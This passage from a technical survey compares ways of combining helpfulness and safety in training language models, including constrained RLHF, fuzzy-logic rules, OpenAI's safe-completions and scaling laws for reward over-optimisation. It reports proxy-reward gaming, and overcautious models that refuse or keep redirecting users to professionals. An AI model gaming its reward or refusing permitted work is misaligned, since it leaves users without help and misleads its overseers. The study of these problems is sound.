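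We can't attribute all of this to the constraint, because each round also brought new prompts and labels. A comparison with fixed weights isolates the constraint's effect better. The researchers trained models on reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, trying seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. The extreme multiples improved one goal but worsened the other, and GPT-4 judged even the middle ones, 1 and 2, worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to Safe RLHF's final multiplier leads to the same optimum, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap. Adjusting the weight during training at least avoids that search.

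A policy can meet a limit on mean cost even when many of its replies are harmful. If half the replies have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 4, the mean is −3, which meets the limit used in the last two rounds. But the cost model predicts that annotators would call the replies with a cost of 4 harmful 98% of the time.

### Safe replies that pay for unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, replaces each reply's cost C with max(0, C), so a very safe reply counts as zero and can't offset a harmful one. In each batch, RePO trains only for helpfulness on the safe replies and trades helpfulness against harm on the unsafe ones.

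An ordinary multiplier may not work for this constraint. The mean of max(0, C) has to be at most zero, but it can't be negative, so no policy can satisfy the constraint strictly, as Slater's condition requires. RePO therefore uses a penalty weight that rises, up to a cap, whenever there are unsafe replies and never falls.

| Starting model | Method | Mean cost | Replies with cost of zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4 |
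|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF model based on Llama has a mean cost well below zero, yet almost a quarter of its replies are unsafe. RePO reduces that share to under a tenth, and its models also score higher on helpfulness than those from Safe RLHF. The figures from GPT-4 are much lower throughout. GPT-4 judged replies to a partly different set of prompts, but the cost model that supplied the other figures also guided training, so those figures probably make both methods look better than they are.

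### Guarantees and tail risk

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a formal test to Safe RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. During training, it uses a pessimistic constraint that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean cost. It then uses the reserved prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the mean cost. If the bound is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the company might keep its old model.

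In 30 runs with an allowed failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs would be 4%. The researchers also tried five limits from 0 to −12, running each method once per limit. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The guarantee covers only the mean of a learned cost, on prompts like those in training, so it doesn't exclude rare harmful replies or errors in the cost model. It also applies to only one run, so a company that kept retraining until something passed could face a much higher risk, up to 41% after five independent attempts each with a 10% risk. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF used to set its zero point, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning.

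Other work addresses rare, high-cost replies. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) built CVaR into training and tested it on reducing toxicity and changing the sentiment of text. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. Their ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, meaning the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any quantile, from the safest reply to the most harmful.

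Full dominance can be too strict. If the reference policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, a policy that dominates it must give A no more often and C no less often, so the reference policy is already the most helpful one allowed. The method, called RAD, relaxes this by adding up the quantiles at which the new policy has a lower cost and requiring the total to be large enough. Quantiles at which the new policy is worse don't count against it, so the mixture of 90% B and 10% A could pass even though it never refuses. Designers can give more weight to the worst quantiles, and some weightings reproduce CVaR or the ordinary mean. In tests on two sets of harmful prompts, RAD's replies were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful.

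Two other methods postpone the choice until the model is in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as it generates text. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that works at many levels of risk aversion and lets the user pick one. That respects people's different attitudes to risk, but it is poorly suited to protecting a user from her own enthusiasm about resigning, because she picks the level herself.

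### Putting safety first

A strict lexicographic order uses helpfulness only to break ties in safety, and it ranks C, the refusal, above A and B. C would still rank first if B's safety score were 0.99.

Strict priority always chooses a refusal if refusals have the highest safety score for every message, which is likely when the score counts only the harm in what a reply contains. Helpfulness matters only when safety scores tie exactly, and this almost never happens with scores from a learned model. Also counting the harm from what a reply leaves out would help. If C's score fell to 0.60 because nobody asked the user about her savings, strict priority would choose B. But it would still choose a useless reply that scored 0.81 for safety over a very good one that scored 0.80.

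A thresholded order treats all replies above a safety threshold t as equally safe. It compares replies on min(s, t) first and breaks ties on h. With t at 0.75, B and C tie on safety, and B wins because it is more helpful. The order picks B for any threshold above 0.30 and up to 0.80, A for lower thresholds and C for higher ones. It can also choose reply E, at (0.40, 0.80), which no weighted sum picks over both A and C. A rule that ranks replies by the lower of their two scores can choose E too.

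The thresholded order differs from a hard constraint when no reply meets the safety minimum. If the assistant can produce only A and reply D, at (0.60, 0.70), a hard minimum safety score of 0.75 rules out both, whereas the thresholded order chooses D because it is safer. The weakness of the thresholded order is at the threshold, where a reply at (0.20, 0.75) beats one at (0.95, 0.74) even though the 0.01 difference in safety score may be grader noise.

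Meta used a related rule to train Llama 2, an open language model released in 2023. The reward for a reply was its safety score if the prompt had been flagged as a safety risk or the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was its helpfulness score.

This rule never chooses B from the three replies. A request for a resignation letter is probably not flagged, and all three safety scores are above 0.15, so the rule uses the helpfulness scores and chooses A. If the prompt is flagged, the rule uses the safety scores and chooses C. The scores are invented, so the test doesn't show how Llama 2 would have answered, but it shows that the rule doesn't balance helpfulness against safety once a reply clears the threshold.

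Raising the threshold to 0.50 makes B win on an unflagged prompt, with rewards of 0.30 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.20 for C. However, A's reward is now a safety score and C's is a helpfulness score. Without B, the rule would choose the glowing letter (A) over the refusal (C) because 0.30 is more than 0.20, even though the two scores measure different things.

### Soft constraints

A soft constraint allows violations at a price. For each reply, the company could use

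h − ρ × max(0, t − s)

where ρ is the penalty for each unit by which the reply falls short. With t at 0.75, A scores 0.95 − 0.45ρ, while B and C pay nothing and keep their helpfulness scores of 0.70 and 0.20. B wins once ρ is above 0.56, and no increase in ρ ever makes the refusal win. This is the main difference from a weighted sum, which keeps rewarding safety above the threshold and eventually favours C.

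With a limited list of replies, a large enough penalty gives the same result as a hard constraint, provided that some reply meets the threshold. RePO similarly uses a rising penalty, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed one. A moderate penalty suits a vague goal better because tiny differences in borderline cases then have little effect. For example, a reply that scores 0.74 loses only 0.01ρ. The company can also forbid replies that nearly everyone would call harmful and penalise borderline ones.

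### Choosing the threshold

Some constraints have a natural limit. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives drug doses and patients' allergies as examples from medicine. "Does not harm the person you advise" has no such limit, so the company has to decide where to set one among cases that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless.

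To set a safety threshold, the company can start by having raters sort a sample of replies into clearly acceptable, clearly unacceptable and borderline. It then checks the safety scores of the borderline replies. If these run from 0.40 to 0.75, a threshold of 0.40 permits nearly every reply that somebody could defend, while a threshold of 0.75 forbids nearly every reply that somebody could object to. The choice depends on whether it is worse to permit a bad reply or to forbid a good one. For a letter that could cost someone her savings, the higher threshold is easier to justify.

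The company should then add a margin for error, because training doesn't reward replies for being safer than the threshold requires. If the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, a reply with a correct score of 0.70 has a 16% chance of reaching 0.75.

One objection to thresholds is that they hide a value judgement behind a technical-looking number. For example, if the company raises the minimum for average safety from 0.75 to 0.85, the best policy gives B 75% of the time and refuses the other 25%, and the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The company then gives up five times as much helpfulness for each extra unit of safety, although nobody chose that rate.

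Defenders of thresholds can answer that judgements are even harder to see in weights. Nobody can tell from weights of 0.7 and 0.3 which letter the user will get without knowing the scales and the available replies. With a threshold on each reply, the company can show people the worst letter it would allow and ask whether they accept it. This argument is convincing for limits on individual replies but much weaker for limits on averages, because "mean safety of at least 0.75" doesn't show that one user in ten will receive A. A company that uses an average should therefore publish the threshold, the final multiplier and the share of replies below the line.

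## Combining degrees of satisfaction with fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic makes it possible to require both helpfulness and safety without a sharp threshold. Bellman and Zadeh (1970), in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, studied decisions in which the goals or constraints have no sharp boundary, such as a requirement that the cost should not "substantially" exceed a limit. They treat each goal and constraint as a fuzzy set. The decision is the intersection of these sets, and the best option is the one with the highest degree of membership in it.

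Fuzzy logic treats helpfulness and safety as properties that a reply can have to some degree, which removes the difference between goals and constraints. The designer still has to decide how to combine the two degrees into one.

### Five rules for "and"

For a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1, the main candidates are:

- **Minimum:** min(h, s).
- **Product:** h × s.
- **Łukasiewicz rule:** max(0, h + s − 1), named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz.
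- **Power mean:** ((h^p + s^p) / 2)^(1/p). The ordinary average has p = 1 and the harmonic mean has p = −1. As p approaches 0, the result approaches √(hs), the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the minimum.
- **Ordered weighted average:** v × (lower score) + (1 − v) × (higher score). The weights belong to positions in the ranking instead of to particular goals. With v = 1, this is the minimum.

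The table applies them to the glowing letter (A), the letter with a calculation (B), the refusal (C) and the bare outline with advice to see a financial adviser (E).

| Rule | A (0.95, 0.30) | B (0.70, 0.80) | C (0.20, 1.00) | E (0.40, 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.285 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
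| Ordered average, v = 0.7 | 0.495 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

All five rules choose B. If the assistant can't write B, four of them choose E, which no weighted sum ranks above both A and C. The Łukasiewicz rule chooses the glowing letter instead. This rule adds h and s, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero, so when h + s is above 1, a gain in one score offsets an equal loss in the other.

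The other rules limit compensation in different ways. Under the minimum, A's total stays at 0.30 however good the letter is. The product allows some compensation, but the same drop in s requires a larger proportional rise in h when s is already low. To keep the product the same, h has to rise by a seventh when s drops from 0.80 to 0.70, and to double when s drops from 0.20 to 0.10. The ordered average trades one score for the other at a fixed rate that depends on which is lower. With v = 0.7, a unit of the lower score counts as much as 2.3 units of the higher one.

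All five rules are monotonic, meaning that the total never falls when a score rises, though it may stay the same. The minimum gives 0.30 both to A and to a useless reply at (0.30, 0.30), although A dominates that reply. A company that uses the minimum therefore needs to break ties with the other score.

### Where the learning signal disappears

Many learning systems improve by following the gradient, which is how much the total changes when each score changes slightly. The next table gives the gradient at reply A.

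| Rule | Change per unit of h | Change per unit of s | Where the signal disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | For every score except the lowest |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.95 | For one score when another is zero |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 1 | For both scores when h + s is below 1 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 0.12 | 1.16 | For the higher score as the lower one nears zero |
| Ordered average, v = 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Nowhere |

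The Łukasiewicz rule has no gradient on as much as half of all possible score pairs, according to *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020). Adding goals makes this harder to avoid. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that the rule has a gradient only when n scores add up to more than n − 1, so there is no gradient when ten goals each score 0.89.

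*logLTN* (2023) reports earlier findings that favour the product, with logarithms when there are many factors. The logarithm of h × s is log h + log s, and its gradient with respect to s is 1/s, so the signal for safety grows as safety gets worse. Without logarithms, each poorly satisfied goal weakens the product's signal, and *sLTN* (2026) points out that this compounds over many goals. It suggests power means and geometric means as alternatives, but these need a correction near the ends of the scale. For example, the geometric mean's gradient becomes infinite as s approaches zero.

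These papers study systems that pass gradients through the formula. Reinforcement learning of a language model usually compares the rewards of several sampled replies instead, so the rule needs to give those replies different totals. If every reply in a group has a safety score of 0.30 and a higher helpfulness score, the minimum is 0.30 for all of them, and that group provides no training signal about helpfulness. If every reply has a safety score of zero, the product is zero for all of them, whatever their helpfulness.

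That second case may be what the company wants, since it has no reason to make dangerous replies more helpful. If dangerous replies score 0.01 instead of zero, the products are tiny but unequal. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, which scales these differences up to full size, so training would reward the most helpful of the dangerous replies. A clear violation should therefore score exactly zero, and the company needs another way to get the model to produce its first safe replies, such as training on written examples.

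### The scores still need a meaningful zero

Multiplying a score by a constant doesn't change how the product ranks replies, but adding a constant can. If the company reports safety on a scale from 0 to 10, every product becomes ten times larger and B still wins. Under equal weights, the same change made the refusal win.

Suppose a lenient grader never scores below 0.6, so that s becomes 0.6 + 0.4s. The safety scores are now 0.72 for A, 0.92 for B and 1.00 for C, which leaves the three replies in the same order for safety. But the products are now 0.684, 0.644 and 0.20, so A, the glowing letter, wins. Taking the minimum now also selects A, with 0.72 against 0.70 for B.

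Multiplying the scores therefore requires a meaningful zero, such as the score for a reply so harmful that no amount of help could justify it. Taking the minimum requires even more, because it compares the two scores directly, so 0.70 for helpfulness has to represent the same degree of satisfaction as 0.70 for safety. Stretching only one of the scales can change which reply ranks highest.

The company also has to combine each reply's scores before averaging across replies. If a policy gives A half the time and C half the time, the product of its mean helpfulness and mean safety is 0.37. This is higher than E's 0.32, even though A and C each have a lower product than E. Calculating the product for each reply first and then averaging gives 0.24, which is below E's score.

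### Tests in simulated worlds

*Using Logical Specifications of Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes a small logical language for giving an agent instructions. A person might tell a cleaning robot to "sweep, and either dust or vacuum". "And" takes the minimum of the scores, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" subtracts a score from 1. A condition such as "at least 0.75" scores 1 if the agent meets it and 0 otherwise. For the resignation letter, "safety at least 0.75, and helpfulness" gives A a score of 0, B 0.70 and C 0.20, so the language can also express the thresholds of the previous section.

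The researchers tested the method on a grid where an agent had to stay on a road, avoid hazards and move right. They trained one agent on 50,000 generated instructions and tested it on 100 new ones. It performed nearly as well as agents trained separately on each instruction, and it used as much experience as one of those agents needed for a single instruction. Starting with short instructions and gradually adding longer ones helped. The performance gap grew with larger grids and more objectives.

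They also trained an agent on weighted sums, and the two agents performed about equally well on seven simple combinations of objectives. However, the comparison treats "and" as a sum with equal weights, which is a different objective from the minimum. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to follow many combination rules, but the agent's exact position on a grid determined every score, so none of the scores was vague.

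A strict minimum becomes awkward with dozens of goals, because almost any action makes something worse and doing nothing usually wins. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, looked for a compromise between the minimum and the sum. They transform each objective's value x, where zero means no change, and then add up the results. Their most successful transformation was

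f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

Losses therefore count for more than gains. An action that gains 5 on one objective and loses 3 on another has a plain sum of 2. After the transformation, the gain becomes 1.79 and the loss −19.09, so the agent prefers to do nothing. If the designer measures both objectives in units ten times larger, the original values become 0.5 and −0.3, the transformed total is 0.06, and the agent acts.

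Smith and colleagues compared this exp-log rule with an earlier method that puts safety first up to a threshold. They used four worlds. In two, the agent carried bottles that it might drop, and in one of these the bottles broke. In the third, it could get a box permanently stuck in a corner, and in the fourth, it could leave doors open behind it. The table gives average scores during training, which combine the task reward with a heavily weighted safety penalty. Higher scores are better.

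| World | Rule | Original scales | Task reward × 100 | Safety penalty × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | Exp-log | 5.57 | 5.38 | −4.33 |
| | Threshold | 2.55 | 2.04 | −0.21 |
| Unbreakable bottles | Exp-log | 27.44 | 27.11 | 16.39 |
| | Threshold | 26.40 | 27.41 | 17.02 |
| Box | Exp-log | 11.06 | 10.86 | 2.97 |
| | Threshold | 10.91 | 9.90 | 10.67 |
| Doors | Exp-log | 4.31 | 4.94 | 2.98 |
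| | Threshold | 4.51 | 4.01 | 2.06 |

The exp-log rule clearly helped with breakable bottles, where mistakes are irreversible, and it still performed well when task rewards were larger. It performed much worse in three of the four worlds when safety penalties were larger. Smith and colleagues explain that they designed their transformations for values between about −3 and 3, while these worlds had penalties as large as −50. By the end, all the methods had learned the tasks about equally well, so the advantage was in making fewer mistakes during training.

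They also propose that the agent ask a person when the transformed total rules out an action that the plain sum would have chosen and the agent has no other workable plan. An assistant could likewise ask a person about a letter that is helpful but might be unsafe.

El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, build a similar language on the power mean. Each objective has a fulfilment between 0 and 1, and "and" is a power mean with p at or below zero. The designer can also raise an objective's starting level, so that the agent works on the other objectives first. One attraction is a guarantee about the worst score. If n objectives have a power mean of y, then none of them is below

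(n(y^p − 1) + 1)^(1/p)

If two goals have a power mean of 0.5 with p = −2, each scores at least 0.38, whereas an ordinary average of 0.5 allows scores of 1 and 0. (The paper gives 0.38 as the minimum for a power mean of 0.9, but its formula gives 0.83.) The difference is larger with more goals. Ten goals can average 0.9 when one of them scores zero, but if their power mean is 0.9 with p = −2, every goal scores above 0.54.

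The researchers tested the language together with a new training algorithm on standard simulated control tasks. On a spacecraft-landing task, their agent reached the target score after 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for the best competing method and 128,000 for the algorithm they had built on. On a one-legged hopping robot, the figures were 27,400, 66,600 and 154,400. In a separate comparison on the hopper, their algorithm averaged a reward of 2,289 after 48,000 steps with the logic and 750 without it. Without the logic, agents often earned about 1,000 by standing still, which the logical specification rated at almost zero fulfilment.

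The power mean is probably not the only reason for the improvement. The logical specification for the hopper scores the speed of each limb, while the standard reward uses only forward speed, so the designer also gave more detail about what she wanted. El Mabsout and colleagues concede that their algorithm performs worse than its competitors after long training. It also depends on accurate estimates of how well the agent will fulfil each objective, because an overestimate makes the agent neglect that objective.

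### Turning rewards into probabilities

Reward models for language models don't produce scores from 0 to 1. Their outputs have no natural zero, so multiplying them makes no sense. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* by turning each reward into a probability.

They first choose a benchmark reply for each message and call a reply "good" on a property if raters would prefer it to the benchmark. If r is the reward of the reply and r₀ that of the benchmark, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

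P(good) = σ(r − r₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀)))

Training that maximises a utility u with a KL penalty of weight β leads, in the ideal case, to the policy

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(u(y) / β)

Suppose the company would like replies drawn from the reference policy on the condition that they are good. By Bayes' rule, each reply's probability should then be proportional to π_ref(y) × P(good). Wang and colleagues allow for a stronger or weaker version by raising P(good) to the power 1/β. The two expressions match if

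u = log P(good) = log σ(r − r₀)

With several properties, they want the reply to be good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁₀) + log σ(r₂ − r₂₀) + …

The company can therefore keep adding rewards if it transforms them first. Adding the transformed rewards is equivalent to applying the product rule in logarithmic form, with probabilities instead of degrees of satisfaction.

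Suppose reply X beats the benchmark 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while reply Y beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so with β = 1, training on that sum leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Training on the transformed rewards multiplies the ratio by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8, in favour of X.

The transformation also discourages further improvement to replies that are already very good. If one reply beats the benchmark 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time, raw rewards make the second about ten times more likely relative to the first. Transformed rewards change the ratio by only 1%. The smaller change is appropriate when the reward model can't reliably distinguish between two very good replies.

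The benchmarks replace the weights. A low benchmark for helpfulness is easy to beat, so further helpfulness soon adds little to the combined score and training concentrates on harmlessness. A benchmark is easier to discuss than a weight, because people can read the reply that sets it. When training for harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the benchmark. When training for helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the reward that 85% of the original model's replies fall below. They used lower benchmarks when combining the two goals, because both together are harder to satisfy.

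The independence assumption applies to judgements of a single reply. Suppose half of raters would call a reply helpful and half would call it harmless. Independence implies that a quarter would call it both. The true figure is a half if the same raters give both judgements, and zero if no rater gives both. Wang and colleagues need the assumption because separate reward models contain no information about this overlap. A company could measure the overlap by asking the same raters both questions about a sample of replies.

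They trained two small reward models on public data from Anthropic, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and kept half of the data for the alignment step. They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with many strengths of KL penalty, and scored the results with a larger reward model that they had not optimised against. With a single goal, transformed rewards did better than raw ones at every distance from the reference policy. Training on raw helpfulness rewards led models to format many answers as lists, and training on raw harmlessness rewards led them to repeatedly tell people to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Transformed rewards reduced both problems.

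When the researchers combined both goals, a reply counted as a win if it beat the original model's median on each. They compared transformed rewards with the best of nine weighted sums. Transformed rewards produced more wins both in best-of-n sampling, with up to 191 samples, and in reinforcement learning. They helped even when the policy had changed very little. Over-optimisation could hardly explain the difference there, so requiring success on both goals seems to matter in itself. In a test on helpfulness, both parts of the method were necessary. Subtracting the benchmark without the transformation changed nothing, and using the transformation with one fixed benchmark for every message gave worse results than raw rewards.

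The larger judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may share their mistakes. In the single-goal tests, a language model that had not been trained on the task also preferred the transformed version.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

The most prominent use of the product is in GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for that model. Earlier models learned either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. This worked poorly for dual-use requests, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when a user asked for the details of a firing circuit for a firework compound, but refused when the researchers rephrased the request to sound more suspicious, although the information requested was the same.

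The new method judges the reply instead of the request. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

r = h × s

A safety score of 1 means the reply complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between are for borderline violations of low severity. The helpfulness score is high if the reply does what the user asked or serves her underlying goals and well-being in another way, such as through safer alternatives or a well-explained refusal. A flat refusal scores badly for helpfulness, so it gets little reward even if it is safe. When a full answer would be unsafe, the model can score higher by saying something useful that the policy allows.

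Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and one with safe-completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. In the production one, they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. The team used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about illicit behaviour, and drew four replies per prompt from each model. A reasoning model graded each reply as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

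In the controlled comparison, safe-completions made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for benign and malicious prompts, though it fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts and by small but significant amounts on benign and dual-use ones. In the production comparison, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

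The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safety was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

Human reviewers then compared pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They didn't see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement.

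| Comparison | Model | Replies judged safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Production | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining pairs tied on helpfulness. In the controlled comparison, safe-completions cut the share of ratings at the lowest level, "unsafe", by a third. Reviewers also preferred the new models when asked which reply better balanced being helpful and avoiding harm.

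This is good evidence that the whole method beats training a model to refuse, but much weaker evidence for multiplying h and s rather than adding them. The two controlled models differed in their written training examples as well as their rewards, and only the new reward counted indirect help. Yuan and colleagues never trained an otherwise identical model on h + s, so the improvement might come from better examples or a better definition of helpfulness.

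The automatic graders also have limits. They rate helpfulness only for safe replies, so the two averages may come from different sets of prompts. The helpfulness scale gives a flat refusal the lowest grade, which favours a model trained to offer alternatives. The safety grader must label every borderline reply safe or unsafe, although the training reward allowed for degrees. None of the graders measures the balance between the two goals, so human reviewers were asked to judge it. Both the graders and the reviewers assessed only text, not what happened to users afterwards.

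The test prompts covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. A request for a resignation letter fits none of these. The definition of indirect helpfulness mentions the user's well-being, so reply B could in principle earn a higher reward, but the experiments don't test whether GPT-5 protects people from their own risky plans.

### Minimums and bounded products in 2026

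Some recent systems use the same rules for goals that a program can check. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from a laboratory at the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes chatbots that play characters in games. A reply's reward is the minimum of three scores, each 0 or 1, for following the formatting rules, containing between 1 and 100 characters of speech, and not repeating earlier lines too closely. With scores of 0 and 1, the minimum equals the product, and a reply that fails any test gets a reward of 0.

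A model learns nothing from such a reward if every sampled reply fails. The Kuaishou team chose reinforcement learning partly because its model already met these requirements most of the time. A company whose starting model almost never gave safe and helpful replies would get very little signal from the same rule.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026), which trains models to reason with fewer wasted steps, multiplies a score for useful steps by a factor 1 − λr for each of four kinds of low-value step. Here r is the share of steps of that kind and λ is less than 1, so no single kind can reduce the reward to zero. A further factor favours short solutions, but a short and useless solution still gets a low reward because its score for useful steps is low.

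The bound that preserves the learning signal also limits how much reward a dangerous reply can lose, which is a drawback for a safety goal. The equivalent reward for the letter would be h × (1 − λ(1 − s)). With λ = 0.4, this is h × (0.6 + 0.4s), the same formula as for the lenient grader, and the glowing letter gets the highest reward. B gets the highest reward only if λ is above about 0.48, so a designer should check which reply comes out ahead before choosing the bound.

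### Degrees of truth are not probabilities

If 95% of raters approve of reply A, 30% call it safe, and the two judgements are independent, then 28.5% of raters do both. The product is not a probability if 0.95 and 0.30 are degrees of truth instead.

Degrees also can't be combined in a way that matches how "and" works in ordinary reasoning. Suppose some advice is risky to degree 0.5, and so not risky to degree 0.5. "Risky and not risky" is a contradiction and should get 0, while "risky and risky" just repeats itself and should get 0.5. Both combine 0.5 with 0.5, so any rule that uses only the two degrees must give them the same value. The minimum gives 0.5, the product 0.25 and the Łukasiewicz rule 0. Kit Fine made an objection of this kind in 1975, and it is one reason to prefer his supervaluationism as a theory of vagueness.

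The objection has a practical counterpart when goals overlap, even for a designer who needs only a defensible ranking of replies and not a theory of truth. Suppose the company splits safety into several scores that nearly always agree, such as "warns about the risk" and "doesn't hide the risk". The product then counts the same shortcoming once for each score. With six such scores of 0.80, reply B's total is 0.70 × 0.80⁶ = 0.18, and the refusal ranks higher with 0.20. Repeating equal scores doesn't lower the minimum or the power mean, which El Mabsout and colleagues give as a reason for using the power mean. A company with many overlapping safety scores can therefore take their minimum or power mean first, then multiply the result by helpfulness.

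## How far to optimise an imperfect score

Any rule for combining a company's scores produces a single number that tracks its real goals imperfectly, so training can over-optimise it. The company has to decide how hard to optimise, much as an employer with a poor measure of performance has to decide how large a bonus to offer. Training can also over-optimise several reward models separately, but one combined score is enough to illustrate the problem.

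### Replacing people with a gold model

Finding the point where the real goal peaks requires measuring it many times during training, which is expensive if people do the measuring. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The language models were versions of GPT-3, so the figures are dated, but researchers still use the design.

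One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy model chose from 10 samples, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it picked a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single question jump about like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are

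best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores zero. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Both numbers depend on the method and the reward model. (The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd. The table uses invented values of α and β.

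| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 0.6, β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 | 55 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 25 | 403 |

In this example, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples, but 12 samples, which is about half the distance d to the peak, achieve 75% of the peak gain. For reinforcement learning, stopping at half the distance, which is a quarter of the KL, achieves 85% of the peak gain. These percentages for half the distance hold for any α and β, so a company that stops well short of the peak loses fairly little of the gain.

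Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They found that larger reward models had a smaller β, and that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

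At a given KL, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their formula also suggests that, instead of stopping, one could retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons during the run. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, splitting the run into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the gold score. In the example, two rounds would raise it from 1.48 to 2.50, though those assumptions probably won't hold exactly.

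The set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. With 30,000 samples, the proxy's answer to the riddle was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than "A sponge". The gold and proxy models are also of the same type, so they may make the same mistakes, and the policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Finally, the gold model gives an exact score even to replies that careful people would call borderline, whereas a real vague goal may have no exact peak.

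### Training directly on preferences

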